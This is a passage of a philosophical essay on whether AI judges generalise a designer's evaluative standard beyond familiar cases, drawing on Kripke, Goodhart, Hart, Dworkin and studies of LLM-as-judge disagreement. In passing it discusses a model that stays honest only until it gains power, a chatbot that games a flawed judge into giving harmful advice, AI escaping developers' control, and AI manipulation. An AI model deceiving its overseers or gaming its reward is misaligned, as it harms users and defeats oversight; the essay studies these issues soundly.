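Arvan's argument is stronger when applied to a model that would behave honestly only until it gained power. If no test ever gives the model power, "always honest" and "honest until powerful" predict the same results, so testing can't change their relative odds. Someone who thought the second was a tenth as likely as the first before the tests should still think so afterwards. They have to judge the odds from what they know about how the developers trained the model and what such training tends to produce. This limits what testing can show, but it falls far short of proving that alignment is impossible.

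The argument also counts against Arvan's own remedy, which is to treat AI systems as we treat people, with police, military and social practices that deter bad behaviour. Our evidence that punishment deters people is finite too, and it is consistent with the hypothesis that punishment will stop working tomorrow. Anyone who trusts that evidence already accepts that some predictions that fit the evidence are more reasonable than others. Premise 2 depends on whether we have grounds to expect the evaluator's verdicts on new outputs to match the designer's.

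### What people share

The problem arises with ordinary words as well as invented functions. Stanley Cavell, an American philosopher, pointed out in 1962 that we learn words in certain contexts and then have to *project* them into others. He wrote that nothing ensures we will project them alike, not even universals or books of rules. We mostly do because we share interests, feelings, a sense of humour, and a sense of what is outrageous or what resembles what. He called all of this "the whirl of organism".

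John McDowell applied Cavell's remark to words that both evaluate and describe, such as "chaste" or "courageous". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains his argument with an outsider who doesn't grasp, even in imagination, the sexual morals behind "chaste". If some purely descriptive feature fixed what the word applies to, the outsider could find that feature and predict how people would use the word in new cases. McDowell thinks this is plainly impossible and concludes that no such feature exists.

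If he is right, a judge that had learned only surface signs of a tactful answer would eventually go wrong. It might have learned that the answers the staff found tactful all opened with an apology and avoided jokes. Then a customer writes to close her late husband's account and mentions that he would have found the whole correspondence very funny. The staff might well approve an answer that jokes along with her, and somebody who knew what tact was for could see why. A judge relying on the surface signs would wrongly reject it.

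One reply to the sceptic builds on what Cavell listed. Wittgenstein held that communication depends on agreement in judgements as well as in definitions. People have similar bodies and training, they find the same continuations obvious, and others correct them when they stray. As *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) summarises his view, a rule has force only within a practice in which people learn it, apply it and correct one another. On Kripke's reading, this is also how we avoid the paradox in daily life. We say that Jones means addition when his answers agree with ours often enough, and others would soon correct a person who answered 5 to 68 + 57.

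This is a good explanation of why people rarely meet a quus-user. It gives us less reason to think that AI judges, which don't share our bodies or upbringing, follow the same rules we do. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a machine can produce sequences that match arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means taking part in a practice where others can evaluate and correct one's performance.

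But whether a machine "follows" a rule in this sense may not matter to someone who wants to delegate to it. A pocket calculator takes part in no practice, yet we trust it with sums nobody has tried before, because engineers know how its circuit works and that it carries digits the same way whatever the digits are. No one has comparable knowledge of how a large language model decides that an answer is helpful, so the company must rely on its sample and on whatever it can say about what the model has in common with people.

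Perez Escobar and Sarikaya (2024), in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, start from the same Wittgensteinian ideas as the sceptics but draw a constructive lesson. Symbols have no built-in meaning that determines how to apply them in new cases, yet people use them consistently, so something in their communities must keep that use consistent. They try to identify the factors that align people with one another, and propose that developers control the same factors when assembling training data and writing fixed guardrails. They also argue that techniques which already work in AI safety fit this picture. That fit is fairly weak evidence for their framework, since one could probably describe many techniques as training or correction.

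The reply also implies that if correction keeps people using a word the same way, agreement depends on continued correction. That would be inconvenient for the imaginary company, which stopped correcting its judge after 300 answers.

### Simple rules and simpler shortcuts

Quus looks gerrymandered in a way that plus doesn't. The American philosopher David Lewis addressed Kripke's puzzle in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), where he argued that some properties are more *natural* than others because they mark real similarities between things. On his view, when a person's usage fits several candidate meanings, the more natural candidate has the better claim to be what the person meant. This is why "plus" means plus rather than quus, and "green" means green rather than grue.

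Kripke had considered a version of this idea. He replied that simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses but can't tell us what they are about, and the sceptic denies that there is any fact for them to be about. Lewis can answer that naturalness is part of what makes it a fact that someone means plus, rather than merely evidence for it. The two disagree about whether anything in the world could make this a fact, but few people outside philosophy need to wait for that to be resolved.

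Goodman's puzzle raises a more practical difficulty, because what counts as simple depends on the vocabulary one starts with. "Grue" seems complicated to us because its definition mentions a time. People who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen", which applies to things that are blue and already observed or green and not yet observed, would find "green" the odd word. They would define it as grue if someone has observed the thing and bleen otherwise. Lewis would say that our vocabulary fits the world better than theirs, and he may be right. Even so, a designer who relies on simplicity needs the evaluator's learning process to favour the same vocabulary.

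McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same training data and differed only in a few random starting values and the order of the examples. On ordinary test sentences, their accuracies were all between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers also tested pairs in which the subject and object were swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. On these pairs, accuracies ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

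The copies that scored near zero behaved as if one sentence followed from another whenever the two contained the same words. This rule is simpler than the right one and works quite well on ordinary sentences. BERT is tiny by current standards, and today's models would probably get this swap right, but the experiment shows why a preference for simplicity gives mixed support to premise 2. That preference favours plus over quus, because quus is plus with an extra clause, but it also favours "longer answers are better" over "answers that leave the customer better off are better". Human standards for advice are complicated, and any complicated standard is likely to have simpler ones that nearly match it on familiar cases.

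### Concepts learned from human text

A language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing before it is given the company's 300 answers. That writing includes novels, court judgments and complaints that use the words "helpful", "tactful" and "misleading", as well as arguments about what the words mean. A defender of premise 2 can therefore say that the model learned human concepts from the way people use them, and that the 300 answers only needed to indicate which concept the company had in mind.

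*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) rejects this, arguing that a model based only on finite past uses can't capture what an expression means, because any amount of past use fits infinitely many quus-like interpretations. The premise is correct, but children also learn from finite past use, so the argument, if it worked as it stands, would show that children can't learn to add either. It needs to identify something else that children have and models lack.

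*Machines of Meaning* (2024) argues that rules are models of regularities in people's behaviour, and that interacting helps people converge in how they understand language. A child who misuses a word gets a puzzled look within seconds, while a model trained only to continue text gets no such feedback. Developers usually add a later stage in which people or other models rate the model's answers, so children and models differ in how much feedback they get, and nobody knows how much that difference matters.

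The close match between some AI judges and human experts suggests that language models predict fairly well how people will apply evaluative words to cases the models haven't seen. On McDowell's view, an outsider couldn't do this without at least an imaginative grasp of the point of the words. Either the models have something functionally equivalent to such a grasp, or he underestimated what an outsider could learn from a great deal of text. Both possibilities are encouraging for someone who wants to delegate, but the expert comparisons involved familiar kinds of answer, so they don't show how far the grasp extends.

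Even a model with every human concept might not apply the one the designer wants. Besides the concept of good advice, it would have the concepts of advice that sounds good, advice that a tired member of staff would approve and advice that a company's lawyers would like. All of these may fit the 300 verdicts, and the more concepts a model has, the more candidates there are. Training on human text is a good reason to think that the right standard is among those available to the judge. That makes premise 2 much more plausible than it would be for a system that had seen only the 300 answers, but it doesn't explain why the judge would apply one candidate rather than another.

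### Why standards separate at the extremes

Two standards that agree on familiar cases are most likely to disagree on the cases least like them. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, Scott Alexander (2018) observes that people with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip. Measures of happiness also diverge. Scandinavia comes top when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin America when they ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is. A child who learns the word "happy" from clear cases, such as a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain, could have learned any of these three meanings. She will still have an opinion about whether a contented Finn with few strong emotions is happier than a cheerful Costa Rican who is less satisfied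 with his life, and another child who learned from the same cases may have the opposite opinion. Alexander imagines two such people who agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and so might never find out that their concepts differ.

Suppose that two standards give scores that follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.9. An answer that is z standard deviations above average by the first standard is then, on average, 0.9z above average by the second. The best of a million answers by the first standard will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average, and we should expect it to be about 4.4 above average by the second. If the second standard is the right one, choosing by the first loses about a tenth of the possible gain, and the chosen answer is still far above average by both. An imperfect correlation is therefore not enough to make selection produce bad answers, however many candidates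 there are, as long as the same relationship holds for extreme scores.

Alexander noticed this himself. People with great grip strength still have pretty good arms, he writes, while a universe full of euphoric nervous tissue isn't the second-best outcome from a religious point of view but an abomination. He replaces the scatter plot with a map of the San Francisco Bay Area's trains. From Balboa Park to West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Moral systems all fit the familiar stretch, on which stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good, because people built them to fit it. (He says that this is a problem for those who, like him, think that ethics is about our own conception of morality. Someone who thinks that there are independent moral facts can try to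 do whatever is actually right.)

Advice about saving money can follow the same map. Say that the company's chatbot suggests ways for customers to cut their household bills, and that a plan which takes h hours of the customer's time saves 100√h dollars. The judge's standard is the money saved. The staff care about that too, but they count each hour of the customer's time as a cost of $20, so by their standard a plan is worth

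$$100\sqrt{h} - 20h$$

dollars. They approve any plan with a positive value. The table gives both scores for a few plans.

| Hours the plan takes | Judge's score (dollars saved) | Staff's score (dollars saved, less time) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50 | 45 |
| 1 | 100 | 80 |
| 6.25 | 250 | 125 |
| 25 | 500 | 0 |
| 100 | 1,000 | −1,000 |

Familiar plans, such as switching to an annual tariff, take an hour or less. The judge and the staff approve all of them, and both reject any advice that would lose the customer money. They also rank these plans in the same order, because both scores rise with the hours a plan takes, up to 6.25 hours. Their agreement rate is 100% and kappa is 1, whether the sample contains 300 plans or 300,000. Beyond 6.25 hours, they rank plans in opposite orders. Beyond 25 hours, the judge approves plans that the staff would reject, and it gives higher scores to those that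 would harm the customer more on balance. A stronger chatbot trained to maximize this judge's scores would tell people to spend a hundred hours a year haggling with suppliers.

The judge in this example left out a cost that was too small to affect any verdict in the sample. Randomness and bad luck played no role. Something similar can happen whenever part of a standard makes no difference in familiar cases, and people often don't mention such parts because they take them for granted.

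The essay *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* objects that positive emotion and meaning conflict throughout, not just at the extremes, because a meaningful life consists of struggling against adversity for an important goal. That may be a fair complaint about happiness, but the dangerous pairs of standards are those that agree until the cases become extreme. If two standards conflicted everywhere, they would soon produce disagreements in an ordinary sample, and the company would find out.

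### The same worry about people

If small differences between standards grow this much, a human evaluator might not be safe either. Joe Carlsmith explores this concern in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024). Yudkowsky and others have argued that value is fragile, so an AI system that pursued slightly wrong values with enormous power would produce a nearly worthless world. The usual support is *extremal Goodhart*, the idea that two goals may correlate within a limited range of options but stop correlating in the much larger range that powerful optimisation searches. Carlsmith points out that this argument applies to any two agents whose values differ a little, which includes any two people.

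Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky thinks a future of one perfect experience on endless repeat would be worthless, as would a future of people in machines that simulate a good life. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with either. He also compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups think in similar ways and even read the same blogs, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it. Taken to its conclusion, the argument would make each person distrust everyone else, and then even their own future self, whose values might change slightly after reading a book.

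The bleak conclusion could be avoided if people's values would converge after enough thought, but Carlsmith calls this "a strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He still doesn't accept the conclusion. He thinks that a great many people would do far better with such power than a machine that wanted only paperclips, and that the fragility argument needs a proper account of when and why the correlation breaks down. He also suspects that much of the horror comes from imagining any single agent with absolute power. People have never had identical values, but they get along partly because they share some norms and partly because nobody has enough power to optimise the world without the others' consent.

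Readers disagreed in the comments under *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* about how much ordinary life supports the worry. One wrote that ordinary people share plenty of concerns, since practically nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and that their values might clash badly only if one of them ruled the universe. Another answered that politics shows values diverging in ordinary situations. Both can be right, because people agree on a vast number of things too obvious to discuss and mostly discuss the things they disagree about.

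The comment that gives the collection its title disputes an assumption behind the whole debate, that people have a set of true values that observers merely have trouble reading. Extracting values from a person requires choices, such as what to do when the person says different things at different times. If so, "the same standard" in premise 2 may not be perfectly definite, even for the staff. Alexander describes a similar problem in himself. His morality seems to tell him to follow the Red Line and the Green Line together, which he can't do past West Oakland, where they split.

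Carlsmith's essay has a fairly mild lesson for the company. Replacing the AI judge with a human contractor would help a good deal, because the contractor's body, upbringing and sense of the outrageous would be much like the staff's, but it would not make premise 2 certain. Still, the company isn't giving anyone control of the universe, and a small difference in standards does less damage when the options are tariffs and contract amendments, especially if customers can complain.

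### Searching for the cases that split

The judge of money-saving plans could pass any number of tests on familiar plans and still fail on a single 30-hour plan. Someone who suspects that two standards differ can therefore check far more efficiently by looking for cases where they disagree than by drawing more cases at random.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, did this for image classifiers. They wanted to know which of several models recognises images as people do, but good models give nearly the same answers on ordinary images. So they took nine models that recognise handwritten digits, and seven that recognise objects in small photographs, and compared them in pairs. For each pair, a computer adjusted the pixels of an image until one model was confident that it showed, say, a 3 and the other was equally confident that it showed a 7. At least one of the two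 models then had to disagree with people. For hundreds of these images, human volunteers rated how likely each of the ten categories was.

The models that best predicted the volunteers' ratings had learned something about what images look like in general, as well as how to label them. Models trained only to label did worse, and no model predicted the ratings fully. It would have been hard to see from ordinary digits alone how the models differed from one another or from the volunteers.

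Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2023) did the same for language in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgements*. They compared nine models, from simple counts of word sequences to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They picked or constructed hundreds of sentence pairs where two models disagreed about which sentence was more likely to occur, then asked people to choose. GPT-2 matched people best, but the constructed sentences exposed serious differences between its judgements and theirs. These models are now very old, so the results are weak evidence of how human-like a 2026 model is, but the method doesn't depend on the models' age.

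In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) constructed images and sounds that produced nearly the same activity in a network's later stages as a natural image or sound did. People often couldn't recognise the constructed images at all. Other networks tended to have trouble with the same images that people did, so each network had apparently picked up quirks of its own that the task didn't require.

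These experiments confirm that premise 2 can fail in practice, not only for functions that philosophers invent. They don't show how often it fails on outputs that people would actually meet, because the researchers built many of their cases to cause disagreement, and some of the images look like coloured noise. Comparing two models also misses any error that they share, and somebody has to settle each disagreement it finds. The volunteers could do so because anyone can say whether a picture looks more like a 3 or a 7.

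## When neither party has a settled standard

A designer's standard can leave some cases undecided. Premise 3 of the four-premise argument overlooks this, because it assumes that the standard is always as settled as people's idea of what the digit 3 looks like and only has to be applied to the new output. An evaluator that copied the designer's standard perfectly would also copy its gaps, and in those cases it would have no designer's verdict to match.

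### No vehicles in the park

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart published the best-known example of such a gap in 1958. In it, a rule forbids vehicles in a park. The rule obviously covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He thought general words have a *core* of settled cases and a *penumbra* of debatable ones. Nobody can deduce the answer in the penumbra from the rule alone, so a judge deciding about roller skates must use discretion.

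The people who made the rule may not have the answer either. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart pointed out that lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and that this leaves their aims unsettled too. Those who banned vehicles from the park wanted peace and quiet and were thinking of cars. They had not considered whether to give up some of that quiet so that children could drive electric toy cars. When a toy car turns up, somebody has to decide whether to allow it, and that decision makes the aim more definite.

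Hart called this the *open texture* of rules, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's "Verifiability" (1945). Waismann imagined a creature that looked like a cat but later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after it died. Past use of the word "cat" doesn't settle whether this creature is one, because nobody had ever needed to decide. He distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people already hesitate over actual shades, though they could settle those cases by agreeing on a colour chart. A word can be clear in every case anyone has met and still have open texture, because no definition covers everything that might happen.

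Sometimes a concept loses something it depended on. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives an example from physics in the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). When physicists gave up the ether, the results that relied on it did not all immediately become wrong, but physicists had to find a new framework and extend those results to it. Armstrong calls the breakdown *model splintering* and the repair *concept extrapolation*, and he means both terms to cover the goals of AI systems as well.

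The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that even Hart's core cases could be uncertain. In his example, local patriots want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it's far from clear that the rule should keep it out. So a case can be open even when every word in the rule has its ordinary meaning, which makes gaps hard to spot from the wording alone.

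### Reasons for being stuck

The imaginary company's staff could fail to reach a verdict for several reasons, and not all of them count against premise 3.

The guidelines might ask for short answers. Sixty words is short, 600 isn't, and at 200 the staff hesitate. This is vagueness, which the company can remove by picking a number. (The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that words like "short" already have an exact cut-off which we can't know. If so, vagueness is a kind of ignorance.)

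Or two managers might have firm but conflicting opinions about whether the chatbot should mention a competitor's cheaper tariff. Each manager's standard settles the case, so premise 3 could be true of either of them, but the company hasn't decided whose standard to adopt as its own.

The tax advice case involves ignorance, which is a problem for premise 4, not premise 3. When customers' AI agents haggle over bills, there may be nothing in the law, the guidelines or the staff's own attitudes that determines how frank the chatbot should be. Only the absence of any answer makes premise 3 false for everyone involved.

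In practice, it's hard to be sure that there is no answer. The staff could study all their past verdicts and find nothing that bears on haggling, but a failed search is weak evidence that there was nothing to find. A famous argument in legal philosophy is that people give up the search much too early.

### Dworkin's right answers

Ronald Dworkin, Hart's successor at Oxford, thought that the law almost always determines how a case should be decided. One of his main examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case in which a young man had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. Read literally, the statute on wills gave him the property. The court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that people may not profit from their own wrongdoing.

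Dworkin concluded that the law contains principles as well as rules. A rule either applies or doesn't, while a principle has weight and can be outweighed by another. So when the rules give no answer, the principles still bear on the case. He imagined a judge called Hercules, with superhuman skill and patience, who finds the theory that best fits past law as a whole and best justifies it morally, then works out what that theory implies. Dworkin held that a hard case nearly always has a right answer in this sense, even if no lawyer can prove it and competent lawyers still disagree.

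Premise 3 is much stronger if he is right. The company has never considered haggling agents, but its staff have approved frank answers to customers and rejected answers that revealed what the company would settle for. The best account of why those verdicts were right might well imply something about an agent that negotiates for a customer. An evaluator that found this implication would be applying the company's own standard to a new case.

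But this makes the standard far harder to apply, which moves much of the difficulty to premise 4. Finding the best justification of a set of verdicts would take the abilities of Dworkin's Hercules, and it requires moral judgement, on which two careful evaluators can differ. Each could sincerely accuse the other of misreading the company. Dworkin accepted that two answers could tie, but thought this would be rare in a mature legal system with a dense record of decisions. The company has only 300 verdicts on billing answers and a few pages of guidelines. Several theories could fit these equally well, justify them about equally well and still disagree about haggling, so one can accept Dworkin's view of the law and doubt that the company's record determines an answer about haggling.

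### When the verdict makes the standard

Suppose there is no right answer about the haggling. The AI judge will still return "approve" or "reject", because its developers built it to return one or the other. Say it approves answers in which the chatbot tells customers' agents the lowest price the company would accept. The chatbot gives 40,000 such answers before the staff notice. By then, customers expect the information and nothing terrible has happened, so the staff add the practice to the guidelines. An audit the next year finds that the staff and the judge agree on almost every haggling answer.

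The audit found real agreement, but it did so because the company had adopted the judge's verdicts. If the judge had rejected those answers from the start, the audit might have found the same agreement on the opposite policy. Psychologists who study choice like an old joke about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they're nothing until he calls them. The four-premise argument needs a judge like the second umpire, who reports what is already there, but where neither party has a settled standard, the judge is like the third and its verdicts create the standard.

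The staff and the judge might still settle on the same standard for haggling if each did so independently. The company would then get the policy it would have chosen anyway, which is most of what it wanted. It could test this by having the staff decide a set of haggling cases before anyone sees the judge's verdicts. Agreement on billing answers is only indirect evidence that the two would agree on haggling, since the billing cases mostly left nothing to decide.

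The hope also assumes that there is one way in which the staff would fill the gap. Suppose that it depends on accidents, such as which example they happen to discuss first, and that they would approve a certain practice with probability p. Two independent runs of the same meeting would reach the same verdict with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which is 58% if p is 0.7. A judge that always approves would match the staff 70% of the time, so it would agree with them more often than they would agree with themselves. No judge could do better without knowing about the accidents. If p is 0.5, the best possible rate is 50%, and the question of how the staff "would" decide has no useful answer.

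### Constructed preferences

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that such accidents can have large and predictable effects. They offered people pairs of bets worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an expected value of $3.94.

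When people chose between the bets in such pairs, they often took the safer one, but when they priced each bet, they often put a higher price on the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversal among gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that poor experimental design was responsible and tried in 1979 to eliminate the effect, but failed. The usual explanation is that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the dollar amounts, while choosing draws attention to the chances of winning.

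Slovic and others concluded that people often have no stored preference to report, so they construct one while answering, and the form of the question affects the result. This is most plausible for unfamiliar decisions. The company's staff probably have a stored opinion about rude billing answers. If they have none about haggling, "approve or reject this answer" and "which of these two is better?" could lead them to construct different standards, each with an equal claim to be the designer's.

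### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) saw people's standards change as they graded AI outputs. They asked nine practitioners experienced in building on language models to design automatic checks for a simple task. GPT-3.5, a long-outdated OpenAI model, had to pick out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and write a sentence about each. The participants graded some of the results with a thumbs up or down, and a tool called EvalGen searched for checks that matched their grades.

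Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after they saw new kinds of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, started by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which *most* of the entries were proper nouns. The researchers called such changes *criteria drift*. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades. A judge trained on those grades would have learned a standard that its designer had already abandoned.

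The participants may only have been discovering what they had wanted all along. That would explain the added criteria quite well, because a person can be against a kind of failure without having imagined it, but it wouldn't explain the relaxed rule about proper nouns, which moved toward whatever the model produced. For this reason Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time. A study of nine people, with at most 40 minutes each, can't establish that, though the researchers mention that teachers also revise their marking schemes as they read more of their students' work.

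*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) followed this up with five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten people who had used such services, and five language models. Each person and model wrote criteria for the same kind of task twice, first after reading only the request and then after reading three AI answers to it. The experts often had precise criteria before they saw any answers. For example, one dietitian would accept only breakfast cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily amount of added sugar. Part of the experts' standard was therefore settled in advance, as one would expect of a profession with guidelines.

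Criteria drifted in this study too. After reading the answers, all of the groups wrote criteria about features the answers contained, so their criteria converged. This suggests a problem for careless tests of the weaker hope. If staff and judge both form their standards by reading the chatbot's haggling answers, they may agree because they read the same answers, and they might have agreed on something else if the chatbot had been trained differently.

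Developers have started to design for drift in criteria. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes a scoring tool that helps users derive criteria from outputs, because people discover criteria by working with them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes an automatic procedure that extracts new criteria from pairs of answers while a model is training. The procedure added requirements for evidence and practicality, and one against listing too many things, which models do to raise their scores. These look like improvements, but the standard at the end of training is no longer the one that people wrote, and it may have changed without anyone deciding that it should.

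### One document, several readings

The obvious remedy is to write a more detailed standard. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. OpenAI publishes a detailed specification of how its models should behave. The researchers generated more than 300,000 requests in which two values conflict, such as one for a short story that makes teenage shoplifting look exciting and has no moral. They gave three AI judges the whole specification and asked them whether each of 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models complied with it.

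| Pair of judges | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |

Claude found fault with 48.1% of the answers, o3 with 35.5% and Gemini with 36.5%. At those rates, chance alone would make two judges agree about 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.42.

In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. o3 passed the answer because it contained no falsehoods, but Claude failed it because leaving out two well-established theories violated factual accuracy. In another, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini passed the refusal under a clause that allows polite resistance to requests against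 the user's interests, but Claude failed it under an exception that lets users transform their own material. No judge was consistently stricter than the others. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and report that most came from different interpretations and few from oversight or error.

These requests were deliberately hard, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary traffic. Disagreement among judges also doesn't prove that there was no answer. If asked, OpenAI's staff might have said at once what they meant about the curriculum, in which case the gap was in the document and not in the designer's standard. Some of the other cases look harder to resolve. All of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The specification includes an example in which the model should help a tobacco company with a business plan without moralising, and Zhang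 and colleagues call this directly analogous. One could answer that the essay would have to contain falsehoods and a business plan wouldn't. Whether the tobacco example covers the vaccine essay depends on the principle behind the example, and identifying that principle is again a task for Hercules.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which five open models judged whether chatbot answers complied with each of 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. The answers came from ordinary conversations in a public collection of chatbot logs. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one judge dissented in more than 85% of them.

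The researchers then tried to reduce the disagreement by rewording rules. They had a single model apply each rule in 12 ways that imitate how lawyers read statutes, some narrow and literal, others broad and guided by purpose. They measured disagreement by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_y p_y \log_2 p_y$$

Here $p_y$ is the share of the 12 readings that give verdict y. With two possible verdicts, H is 0 when all the readings agree and 1 when they split evenly. If one of the 12 differs from the rest, H is 0.41. For the rule "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity", the average H was 0.413. An AI model then rewrote the rule to require the response to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", and the average fell to 0.033.

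Another of the changes increased agreement but may have weakened the rule. The original rule required a response to discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty. The new one requires it not to promote or condone them, and the entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Under the old rule, readers could disagree about a soup recipe, which doesn't oppose slavery. A literal reader would fail it and a sensible one would pass it, whereas both would pass it under the new rule. But an answer that described slavery with complete indifference might also pass now. Most of the human annotators who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. The method, as He and colleagues acknowledge, makes judgements more consistent without guaranteeing that they match what the rulemaker intended.

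Even a clear criterion has an effect only if the judge uses it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took health conversations that a judge had already marked against written criteria and reversed the criteria without changing the answers. The verdict flipped in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. The paper treats every failure to flip as a fault, which seems too strict. An answer that never mentions a drug fails both "explains the dose correctly" and "explains the dose incorrectly". Still, such answers seem unlikely to account for most of the failures, and the remaining verdicts would have depended little on the written criteria.

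Human annotators also have a lot of freedom. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) apply Hart and Dworkin's idea of judicial discretion to the people who compare answers for AI training. They imagine a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. One reply is accurate but alarming, another is soothing, and a third sends the user to a doctor. An annotator who picks one has ranked accuracy, reassurance and expert advice, usually without saying so. According to the summary of their findings in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), the principles conflicted or didn't decide the matter in a large portion of the training data, and annotators sometimes disagreed even when all the relevant principles favored the same answer.

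Buyl and colleagues also found that reward models trained on people's choices could closely reproduce how those people ranked the principles. This gives some support to the weaker hope that an evaluator can learn how its designer uses discretion, at least in the kinds of conflict the designer has already faced many times. But language models trained with human feedback didn't reliably pick up the same ranking, and off-the-shelf models differed from people significantly.

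### Philosophy as generalisation

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith argues that new kinds of conflict call for something closer to philosophy. Philosophers often take a concept such as knowledge, propose an account of it, and test the account on strange cases. If the account conflicts with their intuitions, they revise one or the other until the two fit together, a state they call *reflective equilibrium*. Carlsmith compares this to how a machine-learning system handles data unlike its training data. Our intuitions about familiar cases are like the training data, and philosophy is one of our methods for going beyond them.

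The comparison fails in one respect that matters for premise 3. A classifier can be right or wrong about photos from a new hospital, but Carlsmith thinks some concepts, especially ethical ones, may have no objectively correct extension. His example is whether it's morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Different values give different verdicts, and so can different ways of refining the same values. We might still care a lot about which way an AI system chose, because one of them is *ours*, even though we might be unable to describe it. This is why he asks for "human-like" philosophy and not simply good philosophy. If he's right, a system could extend our concepts in a way we would reject without making any mistake of fact or logic.

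People differ in how they reflect as well as in what they value, which raises the question of whose philosophy the system should follow. Carlsmith replies that this has the same structure as the older question of whose values an AI system should have, and he leaves both open. That is reasonable for his purposes, but his proposal can't be used to assess a gap until a designer is specified. If two founders of the company agreed on every billing answer but reasoned differently about haggling, "as the company would extend it" would have no single meaning.

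He expects that advanced systems will eventually be able to predict how people would extend their concepts. He thinks it will be harder to get the systems to extend them that way in their own decisions. Forecasters can practise on short-term questions and check the results. Ethics never provides such feedback, because a later consensus is evidence of what people came to think and may not show that they were right.

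Carlsmith doesn't think that every gap is dangerous. The features that make a case marginal often make it matter less too. Someone who values life may not know whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer program is alive, but they also have less reason to care about it than about a dog. We probably get philosophical questions wrong all the time, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether some remark was dishonest, without much harm. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest in the cases that matter. It doesn't take subtle philosophy to recognise the worst things an AI system could do, such as killing people or escaping from its developers' control.

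This seems right for most cases the company's judge will see. But stakes don't always fall as cases become less typical. It may be unclear whether a customer's AI agent counts as a customer, and the bill is the same size either way. The company is protected mainly because it can change its policy next month, which isn't true of edge cases in general. Carlsmith similarly says that philosophical mistakes threaten everything only if they lead us permanently down the wrong path.

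### Manipulation

His main exception is manipulation. We care a great deal whether others persuade or manipulate us, but apart from obvious cases like brainwashing, we understand the difference poorly. Most people would call a friend's moving speech legitimate. It's less clear what to call the same speech from a system that predicted the listener's reaction to a thousand versions and picked the most effective one. No parent, teacher or advertiser has had that much control over how people respond, so our judgments about them may not settle this case.

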